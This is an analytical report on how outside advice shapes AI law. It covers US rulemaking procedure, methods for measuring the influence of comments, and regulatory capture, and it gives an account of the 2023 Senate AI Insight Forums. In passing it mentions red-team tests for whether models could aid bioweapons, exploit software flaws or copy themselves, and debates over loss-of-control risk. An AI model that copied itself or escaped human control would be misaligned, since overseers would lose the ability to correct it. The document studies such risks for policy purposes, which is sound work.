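# Whose Expertise Reaches AI Lawmakers: Closed Forums, Public Comment, Expert Panels and Citizens' Assemblies

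## How outside advice enters AI lawmaking

Governments that write law for artificial intelligence (AI) take outside advice from company engineers, academics, lawyers, campaigners and sometimes members of the public with no special knowledge of the subject. This law includes statutes, the rules agencies issue under them, government plans that steer later legislation, and codes of practice that fill in the detail of some statutes. *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, lists parliamentary activity on AI in 67 countries, including many hearings, seminars and round tables with outside speakers.

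Few legislators have built or tested an AI model, so they depend on people who have. In *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) argue that officials tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who developed the technology or invested in it. Those advisers often have a direct interest in whether and how the state regulates AI. A government still needs them because they hold much of the relevant knowledge, but it can choose how to consult them and whom else to consult.

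### Four channels

A closed forum is a meeting with lawmakers or officials that only invited people may attend. The host chooses the guests and questions, and decides whether to publish a transcript, a summary or nothing. The US Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023 took this form. Those who hear the advice don't have to respond to it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in procedure, urges agencies to prepare a summary of such meetings and consider publishing a recording (*Public Engagement in Rulemaking*, 2018), but agencies may ignore this advice. Records can be incomplete even when meetings accompany a public consultation. Australia's industry department held eleven roundtables alongside its 2023 call for written views on AI, but Aaronson and Moreno could not verify who took part because the government released no details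 of the participants.

A docket is the public file in which an agency collects written comments on a proposal or question. The agency writes the questions, and commenters choose whether to take part. In the United States, most agencies post both the questions and the comments on a single website, Regulations.gov. This leaves a far better record than a meeting does. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related dockets at ten federal agencies, although they had to file freedom-of-information requests for some that the agencies had not published. Australian departments also publish discussion papers and invite responses, and Colombia's science ministry has collected comments through an online form.

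A government that wants a detailed analysis can commission an expert panel, a small group of named specialists who write a report for lawmakers. The government picks the members and the question. Austria's parliament did something similar when it commissioned a monitoring report on AI from an institute of the national academy of sciences. The report, which the IPU dates to November 2024, warned of modified malicious code and of personalised fraud using generative AI.

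In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs many panels that advise the president or an agency. Its main requirements are a charter, a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view, open meetings, and records that the public can inspect (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). Federal officials make the final decision after hearing a committee's advice. There were 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year. But the Act does not cover groups that officials assemble to hear individual advice or exchange facts. An agency can therefore avoid the rules on balance and open meetings by asking ten chief executives for their individual opinions instead of a joint recommendation. The Act also does not automatically cover panels that advise Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*,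 its original purpose was to open up executive-branch committees, and Congress can decide whether to apply it to a committee of its own.

The fourth channel is the citizens' assembly, for which organisers draw members by lot to mirror the population. The members hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations, normally to the public body that set up the assembly. Specialists appear as witnesses and write briefing papers, so whoever selects them has some of the power that the host of a closed forum has over the guest list. Whether anyone must respond to the recommendations depends on what the sponsoring body promised at the start. IAP2, an association of public-participation practitioners, ranks such promises on a five-step scale that Aaronson and Moreno use in their comparison: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At the lowest step a government only supplies information,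 and at the highest it undertakes to implement whatever the public decides. An assembly can sit at several points on that scale, while a docket is ordinarily a form of consultation, in which the government promises only to hear the public's views.

### What US law requires of an agency

Comments filed in American dockets go to agencies and the White House. They matter to AI law because Congress often writes a statute in broad terms and leaves an agency to make the detailed rules, which can be as binding as a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act (1946) sets the default method for making these rules, called notice and comment.

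Under Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), an agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating its legal authority and either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. It then lets "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes comment periods as typically lasting at least 30 days. After considering the relevant material, the agency adopts the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. It must generally publish the text at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

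That wording does not require the agency to reply. The courts added that duty, as the legal scholar Ronald Levin explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025). For decades judges treated silence on an important objection as evidence that the agency had acted arbitrarily. Then in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015) the Supreme Court described the reply as part of the procedure itself, saying that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". "Comments" here means issues, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. One paragraph from the agency can therefore answer a point that five hundred people made. An agency can meet its duty by giving a sound reason for rejecting a safety proposal. If it gives no reason, or a poor one, a court may strike down the rule as arbitrary.

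Section 553 has wide exemptions. It does not apply to military and foreign affairs functions, or to grants and contracts, and its notice requirement generally does not cover interpretative rules and statements of policy. An agency may also skip the procedure for "good cause". So a department that sets terms for AI through purchasing contracts or guidance may never have to open a docket for public comment.

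Many AI dockets contain no proposed rule. A request for information (RFI) is an open call for views that an agency usually issues before any draft exists. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) places it at the stage where the agency is still deciding whether to act and what general approach to take. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking comes a little later, when the agency has tentative options and wants help choosing among them. ACUS recommends that agencies explain in any later proposal how the early comments influenced it, but the legal duty to respond applies only to comments on the proposed rule.

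Federal agencies sometimes ask the public to comment on a draft AI rule and sometimes ask for ideas without offering a draft. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require developers of certain powerful models to report to it every quarter on their training, security and safety tests (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau gave the public 30 days to comment on the proposal and accepted confidential filings alongside public versions. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the National Science Foundation offered no draft, barred confidential material, and promised only that officials would take comments "into consideration". It also required respondents to let the government reuse their words without attribution, which makes it harder to trace an idea from a submission to the plan.

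The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules both before an agency proposes them and before it makes them final. The Congressional Research Service says one purpose of this review is consistency with the president's policy preferences, so a comment can persuade an agency and still fail at White House review. A president can also undercut all the comments on a rule by revoking the order behind it. On 20 January 2025, about three months after the comment period closed on the 2024 reporting rule, President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule implemented.

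Public comments to agencies reach Congress only indirectly. Members can read a docket, file comments, question officials at a hearing, withhold funding for a rule or overturn it by joint resolution. But the Administrative Procedure Act, as published by the National Archives, expressly excludes Congress from its definition of "agency", so it does not require legislators drafting a bill to give public notice, consider comments or explain their decisions. Even a good comment to an agency can change a federal AI statute only if a legislator or staff member takes it up.

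### Kinds of expertise

Expertise includes several kinds of knowledge, and a single AI rule may need all of them. The 2024 reporting proposal defined its target models partly by size, as having "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the numerical values that a model learns in training). Judging whether size is a good proxy for danger takes technical knowledge of how developers train models, how tests can miss a capability and how safeguards fail. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial capacity for national defence. Working out whether that statute allowed the government to demand safety test results, and drafting the rule, took legal skill. People who use AI systems in a particular trade have sector knowledge. An aircraft maker, for example, knows how much unreliability it can tolerate in flight, which a model developer may not know.

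The fourth kind is the experience of being affected by AI. A job applicant rejected by an automated screening system can describe how the refusal arrived and whether there was anyone to appeal to, without knowing anything about the software. The Australian Senate's committee on adopting AI collected such submissions in 2024, asking individuals for their experiences as well as their opinions.

The number of experts in a consultation reveals little about what kind of expertise they have. Aaronson and Moreno report that 57.5% of the 73 people who answered Colombia's consultation on its AI roadmap came from academia. When asked to tick their areas of expertise, 79.5% chose education, research and innovation, and 19.2% chose privacy, cybersecurity and defence. Those categories don't show how many respondents had ever tested a model, even though the consultation was very expert by the usual standard.

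Advisers also differ in how they use what they know. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of science policy between the issue advocate, who brings evidence that narrows the choice towards a favoured policy, and the honest broker, who brings evidence that widens the range of options. The same engineer might act as either, depending on the employer and the question.

### When a safety worry becomes a legal duty

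A technical safety concern is a claim that an AI system could cause serious harm through its capabilities, its misuse or a loss of human control, together with the tests or safeguards proposed against it. The definition includes tests and safeguards because a lawmaker cannot do much with a warning alone. The 2024 reporting proposal illustrates the range of concerns. It covered the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The European Commission uses a related term, "systemic risks", for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others of equivalent impact. Disputes over copyright or market share may be just as important to the people involved, but they are not technical safety concerns.

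One claim about AI risk is that a model may have a dangerous capability that nobody will notice unless somebody looks for it. The matching safeguard is testing before release. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The timing is not in Article 55 but in *Recital 114*, which calls for evaluation "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties by themselves, so an adviser who wanted testing before release got a binding requirement to test, with the timing only in the explanatory text.

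Incident reporting rules address another worry, that outsiders may never learn of a failure inside a company. Technical advice is adopted or lost in the details of such rules, including deadlines and what a report must contain. Article 55 obliges providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), sets fixed deadlines. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat. The statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, adds that the report must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, so reporting also covers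 systems the public has never seen.

### Closed doors and open ones

Supporters of closed meetings argue mainly that people speak more candidly when competitors and journalists are absent, that companies can discuss test results and security weaknesses they would never publish, and that meetings are quick because the host needs no comment period or charter. According to ACUS, participants in any meeting, open or closed, can respond to one another and sometimes change their positions, whereas people who submit written comments tend to assert positions they already hold.

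Confidentiality is a weak argument for closed forums, because a document can be kept secret without hiding who attended or what they asked for. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted confidential filings in an open docket, and Article 55 protects trade secrets that companies are legally required to hand over. Candour is harder to achieve without closed meetings, but they also carry a risk. The Senate committee behind the 1972 advisory committee law, quoted by Stuessy and Marchsteiner, warned that without public scrutiny "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision-makers.

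There are three arguments for openness. First, officials start with incomplete information and unexamined biases, as the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg puts it in work that Levin discusses, and a wide range of comments helps to correct both. Second, when an agency has to give reasons, courts and the public can check them. Third, openness supports legitimacy, because people whom a rule disadvantages are owed an explanation and will more readily accept a government that takes their arguments seriously.

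Weinberg doubts that an open docket gives everyone an equal say. He argues that officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants, and that much of the consultation behind a rule takes place where the general public cannot join in. ACUS similarly warns that early calls for comment may reach only people who already follow the Federal Register. Well-resourced participants can also gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material, a problem the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. An open docket does not prevent this and may make it worse.

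The record of actual consultations can support or weaken these claims about behaviour. If the benefit of a closed forum is candour, lawmakers should learn something there that the same companies had not already put in their public filings. If the benefit of a docket is breadth, the final text should include some point that only an outsider raised.

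## How to test whether advice changed a law

To find out whether an outsider's advice changed a law, an investigator needs the text from before and after the consultation and a list of what each participant asked for. Participation alone proves little about influence. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee points out in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019) that American law gives the public a right to take part in rulemaking but no right to influence it.

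### Tracing requests through the text

The first of the six steps is to list everyone who took part, including those who got nothing they asked for, because a list of only the successful participants would make any consultation look effective. The investigator also records whom each participant works for or represents, which can be hard. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, audited rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found the organisation field empty throughout the bulk data from Regulations.gov, so they had to guess from the comments' titles which ones came from organisations. A loose method classed 28.6% of comments as coming from organisations, and a stricter one 14.4%.

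The second step is to record when each participant submitted written filings, met officials or got early access to a draft. A company that discusses a draft with officials in March has a better chance of changing it than a researcher who first reads it in June. Access doesn't prove influence, but the dates rule out some claims, because a participant can't have shaped a clause that officials wrote before hearing from that participant.

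Third, the investigator splits each submission into distinct requests. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US rules, splits both rules and comments this way. From a short rule closing an area of water to the public, its software extracts the prohibition and the exception for authorised people as separate entries. A usable request names a provision and the change wanted. An investigator can check a final text for "report incidents within three days instead of fifteen", but not for "take safety seriously". When many people make the same request, it makes sense to count it once and list its backers. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, groups commenters into lobbying coalitions and codes by hand whether each coalition got what it wanted.

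The fourth step is to compare every request with the text before and after, looking for uptake. Uptake is a change in an official text that matches what a participant asked for and was not already in the draft. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* applies this reasoning to a single concern in a hand-coded sample of 182 rulemakings. If a draft does not mention environmental justice, activists raise it, and the final policy then addresses it, their pressure may have mattered. A technical safety concern can be traced in the same way.

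Software that measures similarity of wording does this comparison badly, because a small change in wording can greatly change a legal duty, as when "fifteen days" becomes "fifty days". Fan and Yao used such a program to sort changes into editorial and substantive ones, then checked 150 pairs of provisions by hand, asking whether a regulated party would have to behave differently under the new text. The program agreed with the human readers little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.137, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Among the heavily commented provisions, the program labelled 58 changes editorial, and the hand check reduced that number to 15.

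Fifth, the investigator looks for other causes. Agencies also change drafts because of court cases, deadlines, second thoughts among their own staff, private lobbying and White House review. Yackee reports that when interest groups lobbied during the final White House review, the text of the rule changed by 18% on average at that stage, in data from 2005 to 2011. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 interest-group comments, found that congressional attention constrained the groups' influence. One way to separate these causes is to look for an unusually detailed request that only one participant made and that appears in the next draft. Another is to check how often officials changed provisions that drew little or no comment. In Fan and Yao's data, the EPA revised about half of those provisions, so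 changes to the provisions a group commented on are weak evidence of its influence unless they occur at a higher rate.

The last step is to check whether officials explained the change. A US agency normally discusses comments in the preamble to its final rule, the explanatory text before the binding provisions. If the agency writes that it shortened a deadline because of an engineer's data, that is strong evidence that the data changed the rule, especially if the dates fit. A missing explanation is weaker evidence that advice had no effect, since legislators don't have to explain where a clause came from. Explanations can also mislead, because officials who want a rule to look well founded have a reason to credit outside experts for a decision they had already made.

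### An invented example

Suppose a government publishes a draft AI rule, consults on it and issues a final version. Companies make 40 distinct requests and safety researchers make another 40. The final text contains 20 of the companies' requests and 10 of the researchers'. The companies' success rate appears to be 50%, double the researchers' 25%.

The first draft, however, already contained 15 of the industry requests and 2 of the researchers', all of which survived. The consultation can't have put them there. Removing them from both the successes and the total gives the rate that matters for judging the consultation:

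uptake rate = (requests in the final text − requests already in the draft) ÷ (requests made − requests already in the draft)

| | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests made | 40 | 40 |
| In the final text | 20 | 10 |
| Raw match | 50% | 25% |
| Already in the first draft | 15 | 2 |
| Still open when the consultation began | 25 | 38 |
| Open requests that officials adopted | 5 | 8 |
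| Uptake rate | 20% | 21% |

Industry's lead disappears. Officials seem to have granted both groups' open requests at about the same rate. The researchers' rate is higher, but one more success for industry would raise its rate to 24% and reverse the order.

Even this reading assumes that all requests are equally important. Suppose that 5 of industry's 25 open requests and 10 of the researchers' 38 were major, meaning they would change which developers the rule covers or what those developers must do. The rest asked for clearer wording. Industry won 3 major requests and 2 minor ones, and the researchers won 1 major request and 7 minor ones. If a major request counts five times as much as a minor one, industry obtained 17 of a possible 45 points (38%) and the researchers 12 of a possible 78 (15%). Industry is now far ahead, although the final text is the same. The weight of five is arbitrary,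 so an investigator should fix the weights before looking at who won, and publish the unweighted count as well.

Agencies are more likely to grant small requests. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Comments attacking a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies than others but rarely changed the policy. A simple count of successful requests would therefore overstate the influence of a group that asked mainly for clarifications.

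The 15 industry requests already in the first draft are harder to interpret. Companies may have persuaded officials before the consultation opened, in which case the correction excludes their greatest success. Officials may also have reached the same view independently, or copied the provisions from an older law. Some of the 15 may be comments praising what companies had read in the draft. The uptake rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only what changed between two texts.

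Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, argues that interest groups often have important influence while officials are still gathering information and writing the proposal. They can help set the agenda or block it, and a successful block may leave no draft to compare. Yet political scientists studying business influence have traditionally compared proposed rules with final ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. To find earlier influence, an investigator has to search meeting logs, replies to requests for information and previous bills for a dated document in which someone asked for the clause before officials wrote it.

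Counting changes also misses advice that helped keep a provision in the law. Suppose a draft requires testing before release, companies ask officials to delete the requirement, researchers ask them to keep it, and it stays. The researchers got what they asked for, but a count of changes would record no uptake of their advice. An investigator should record such cases separately, along with safety provisions that were dropped from the draft. These may be the most important entries when the advice concerns safety.

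### What happens to comments on US rules

Political scientists have tested influence on US rulemaking for decades, mostly on rules unrelated to AI. The best-known result comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. Earlier research had found little sign of such an advantage.

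Large numbers of comments alone seem to achieve little for ordinary citizens. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters, during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The agency cited the campaigns less often than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes that commenters requested, especially those requested by the campaigns. Balla and colleagues argue that this is because the law requires an agency to consider relevant material, and form letters contain little of it. Tran and colleagues' review of earlier research describes a survey that supports this explanation. The 115 former EPA regulators surveyed valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

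A reply from the agency doesn't show that a comment changed the rule either. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, used text analysis on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 to track changes in the binding provisions separately from the preamble. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite commenters mainly to build a record that will stand up in court, which fits the duty to respond that Levin describes. The number of times an agency cites a group's submission therefore measures how seriously the agency took the legal risk of ignoring it.

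Fan and Yao looked even more closely, at single obligations such as a deadline, a threshold or a reporting duty. They drew on 70,075 comments from 36 EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022, and found 12,243 usable obligations in 29 of those rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. On its face, this suggests that comments lead the agency to revise obligations.

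The difference became much less certain when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were then 1.54 times as high for heavily commented obligations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes no effect. Perhaps controversial rules attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that chance could explain. Commenters in the sample addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations. Even if the EPA had revised all 684, nearly nine in ten of its revisions would have concerned obligations that none of these commenters mentioned.

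That last figure is uncertain because Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments in their chosen rulemakings. More than half of the EPA comments in the wider collection consisted only of attached files, the format many organisations use. Some of the apparently unprompted revisions may have been prompted by a trade association's PDF that Fan and Yao never read. They also found that organisations dominated the commenting on 87% of the obligations that received only editorial changes, against 57% of those that changed in substance, which does not look like business control. This finding is fragile too, because the first group contains just 15 obligations and the result depends on the looser method of guessing which commenters were organisations. Under the stricter method, organisations dominated too few obligations to allow a comparison.

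Yackee and Yackee's conclusion seems to conflict with Fan and Yao's, partly because they measured different things. Yackee and Yackee examined whose views shaped a rule's content, whereas Fan and Yao examined whether the agency revised an obligation, without recording whether the revision gave commenters what they wanted. An agency could revise half of a rule for its own reasons and still give business the two clauses it cared about most. Fan and Yao fairly object that judging a whole rule at once hides hundreds of separate decisions, but their own measure would not show that business got those two clauses. Their sample also differs, as it comes from one agency, a later period and rulemakings that attracted unusual attention. They acknowledge that their data do not disprove capture by organised interests.

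The choice of unit also explains why *When Will They Listen?* gives a more encouraging picture than Love. *When Will They Listen?* reports the share of issues that led to a change (42%), while Love reports the share of citations that did not (about two thirds), and an agency may cite ten commenters on one issue. About a third of Love's citations therefore accompanied a responsive change, which is not far from 42% of issues.

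*Failure to Capture*, a case study of the Tank Car Rule that the US Department of Transportation issued in 2015, concludes that businesses do not routinely exert anything near systematic control over rulemaking. Business could still have more influence than anyone else, as Yackee and Yackee found, because a group can have the most influence without having control. The evidence gives someone judging an AI consultation good reason to check for a business advantage, but not enough to assume one. None of it supports treating the number of letters or citations as a measure of success.

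### When agreement with industry is capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people use the term far too readily, and that showing a rule serves an industry well is "deeply insufficient" to show capture. By their standard, an investigator needs more evidence than a close match between a final AI rule and what companies wanted.

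They ask for three things. The accuser must define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. There must also be evidence that the industry meant to cause the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A law can match an industry's advice for several innocent reasons, which Daniel Carpenter sets out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter in the same book. Officials may be representing people with a legitimate claim on them. They may have good reasons to give weight to particular features of a firm or industry. Or the industry and the public may want the same thing. For example, an AI developer and a safety researcher might both ask for a secure way to send confidential test results to the government. A rule that provides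 one would match the developer's request without being a result of capture. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find them.

Proof that someone intended to influence a law is not enough either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because he expected the commission to come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of early regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected and gives no direct evidence of what the commission did. A leaked company memo about an AI bill would have the same weakness unless the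 investigator could also show the change in the bill's text.

In the invented example, neither the 20 matches out of 40 nor the 15 requests in the first draft meet this standard. An investigator would need to show that those provisions made the rule worse for the public and that companies got them inserted. Even then, the rule might be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when regulation still does more good than harm despite the industry's influence, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. A weakly captured law should be repaired, so evidence of industry influence on an AI law is not automatically an argument for repealing it.

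The hardest part is defining the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purposes that Congress wrote into a statute as the benchmark and asking whether industry pushed an agency away from them. That works for an agency rule or a code of practice under an existing law, but not for a new AI statute, because the statute itself is what the investigator is testing. The investigator then has to state and defend another standard, such as fewer serious accidents at an acceptable cost.

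Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may make them miss real cases, because they think false accusations are currently the more common error. The risk of missing a case is greatest with closed meetings. If the host publishes neither the requests nor the discussion, outsiders may be unable to prove that companies steered a law even when they did, and officials who acted independently will have just as much trouble proving it.

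## The US Senate's closed AI forums, 2023

Between September and December 2023, four US senators held nine private meetings with company heads, academics, union leaders and campaigners to prepare the Senate to legislate on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, hosted these AI Insight Forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer had argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI, according to Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023).

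The forums informed a nonbinding roadmap that the four hosts published in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. It listed subjects on which they wanted Senate committees to consider acting. The federal rules on advisory committees do not automatically apply to Congress, so the hosts could choose the guests and hold the forums in private.

### How the forums worked

The first forum was a general session, and each later one had a theme: innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk, and national security. The hosts moderated. Other senators and their staff could attend, but the press and public could not. At the first forum, senators in the audience could not ask questions.

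The hosts asked guests at the risk session for written statements of up to five pages, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Schumer's office put the statements online, and the roadmap links to those from the second forum onwards. The hosts also published some opening and closing remarks and a one-paragraph summary of each session, but no transcript. Most of what outsiders know about the discussions comes from guests who talked to reporters afterwards.

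An invitation to a forum did not guarantee an equal chance to speak. The second forum lasted three hours, half as long as the first, and by the fourth, sixteen guests shared two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity who wanted to say more about discriminatory lending algorithms, told Miller that she had no time to raise her hand again. Several people in the room said that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of speaking time.

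In the roadmap, the senators defended the format as a way to get an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge one another. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company and a guest at the seventh forum, gave a similar account in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). He thought the senators who came wanted to learn and nobody was performing for television. He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" and asked why the hosts had shut out the press. Some guests also had reservations about the private setting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*.

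There is little sign that closing the session on risk made guests more candid than they had been in public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell based part of his written statement on his testimony at an open Senate hearing in July, where Yoshua Bengio, another guest, had also testified. Senators had received classified information separately, in a briefing that summer. Guests may have said something new in the discussion, but it wasn't recorded, so outsiders can't check.

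### Who was invited

The senators put the number of experts at "more than 150", while press reports put it at 165. The press figure adds attendance of 127 at the first seven forums, 17 at the session on risk and 21 at the one on national security. It includes only 22 guests from the first forum, but the roadmap lists 31. Nine organisations on that list, including Meta, Google and Palantir, have a second current representative, so journalists probably counted one person for each organisation. Counting all 31 guests raises the total to 174. Five people attended twice, so 169 different people took part.

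The table sorts the 174 places by the affiliation printed beside each name in the roadmap.

| Forum | Companies, investors, trade bodies | Non-profits and think tanks | Academics | Unions | Current and former officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening session | 19 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 31 |
| 2. Innovation | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
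| 5. Elections | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| 8. Risk | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 9. National security | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| All forums | 77 | 53 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 174 |

Business took 44% of the places, but several classifications are debatable. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is counted under think tanks because he chairs one, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs it, is also counted there, and each of them came twice. Michèle Flournoy co-founded a think tank but is also managing partner of a consultancy, WestExec. Moving these five places to business would raise its share to 47%. Three people counted under business could also be classified elsewhere: Bill Gates, who no longer runs Microsoft, Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms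 for a living, and Rick Beato, a musician who owns a studio. Moving only their three places would lower the business share from 44% to 43%. In either case, business was the largest group but not a majority.

The first forum, which most senators saw, was different because business had 19 of its 31 places, or 61%. The guest list also included three union presidents and the heads of two civil rights organisations, so Lazzaro overstates in describing the guests as powerful technology executives only. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who spoke at the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first and glad that later ones were more diverse.

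Affiliation is also only a rough guide to what guests knew and wanted. Aleksander Madry is counted as a business guest, but he was OpenAI's head of preparedness, a job that covers severe risks from the company's own models. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said she hoped for rules that would protect individuals, not just corporations.

The sessions on risk and on national security both took place on 6 December. Academics took five of the 17 places at the session on risk, where the guests included both people who feared a catastrophe and people who thought that fear absurd. The 21 guests at the session on national security included the heads of several companies that sell AI to the military. The main opposition came from one union and two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice. Miller judged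 this session perhaps the least balanced of the nine. The official description in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* listed "maximizing AI development to bolster America's military capabilities" among the session's subjects. This wording assumed that the military should have more AI and left the guests to discuss how.

More than 65 senators attended the first forum. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators at the risk session, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, and five at the national security session. Those figures include senators who came for only part of a meeting. Staff and guests filled more of the room than usual at the risk session, so the advice may have reached other senators through their aides. But a guest with a technical safety concern could not have persuaded a large part of the Senate in person there.

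### What the guests said about risk

Schumer opened the session on risk by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) ends in disaster or turns out well. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. Some guests found the question surreal in a Senate building. In his more sober prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) gave the first hour to risks and the second to solutions, and asked what guardrails, "if any", the long-term dangers called for.

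Bourgon put his probability of doom in double digits and said the exact figure hardly mattered, because all the usual estimates were unacceptably high. Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, refused to give a number. He told Miller that the outcome depends on what people decide, so forecasting it like the weather makes no sense. Some guests answered zero. Russell said they were almost exactly the people "who have a financial interest in the matter", and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

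This is one participant's account, and the hosts did not publish the answers. Even if accurate, it would not show whether money shaped these guests' beliefs or people who already thought AI safe were more willing to invest in it. People can also have a financial interest in raising alarm. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, Ng, an AI researcher who runs an investment fund, argued that large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain licensing rules that would keep out open-source competitors. He added that non-profits use these fears to raise money and that individuals earn speaking fees from them. But guests told Miller that people in the room quickly dismissed the theory that companies stoke fear to block their rivals.

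The sceptics also had arguments that do not depend on anyone's motives. Ng broke one extinction scenario into three steps and guessed at the chance of each over a century. He gave less than 0.1% to a leading AI system going rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1% to other leading systems failing to notice or stop it, and less than 1% to its gaining the means to kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives

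0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million.

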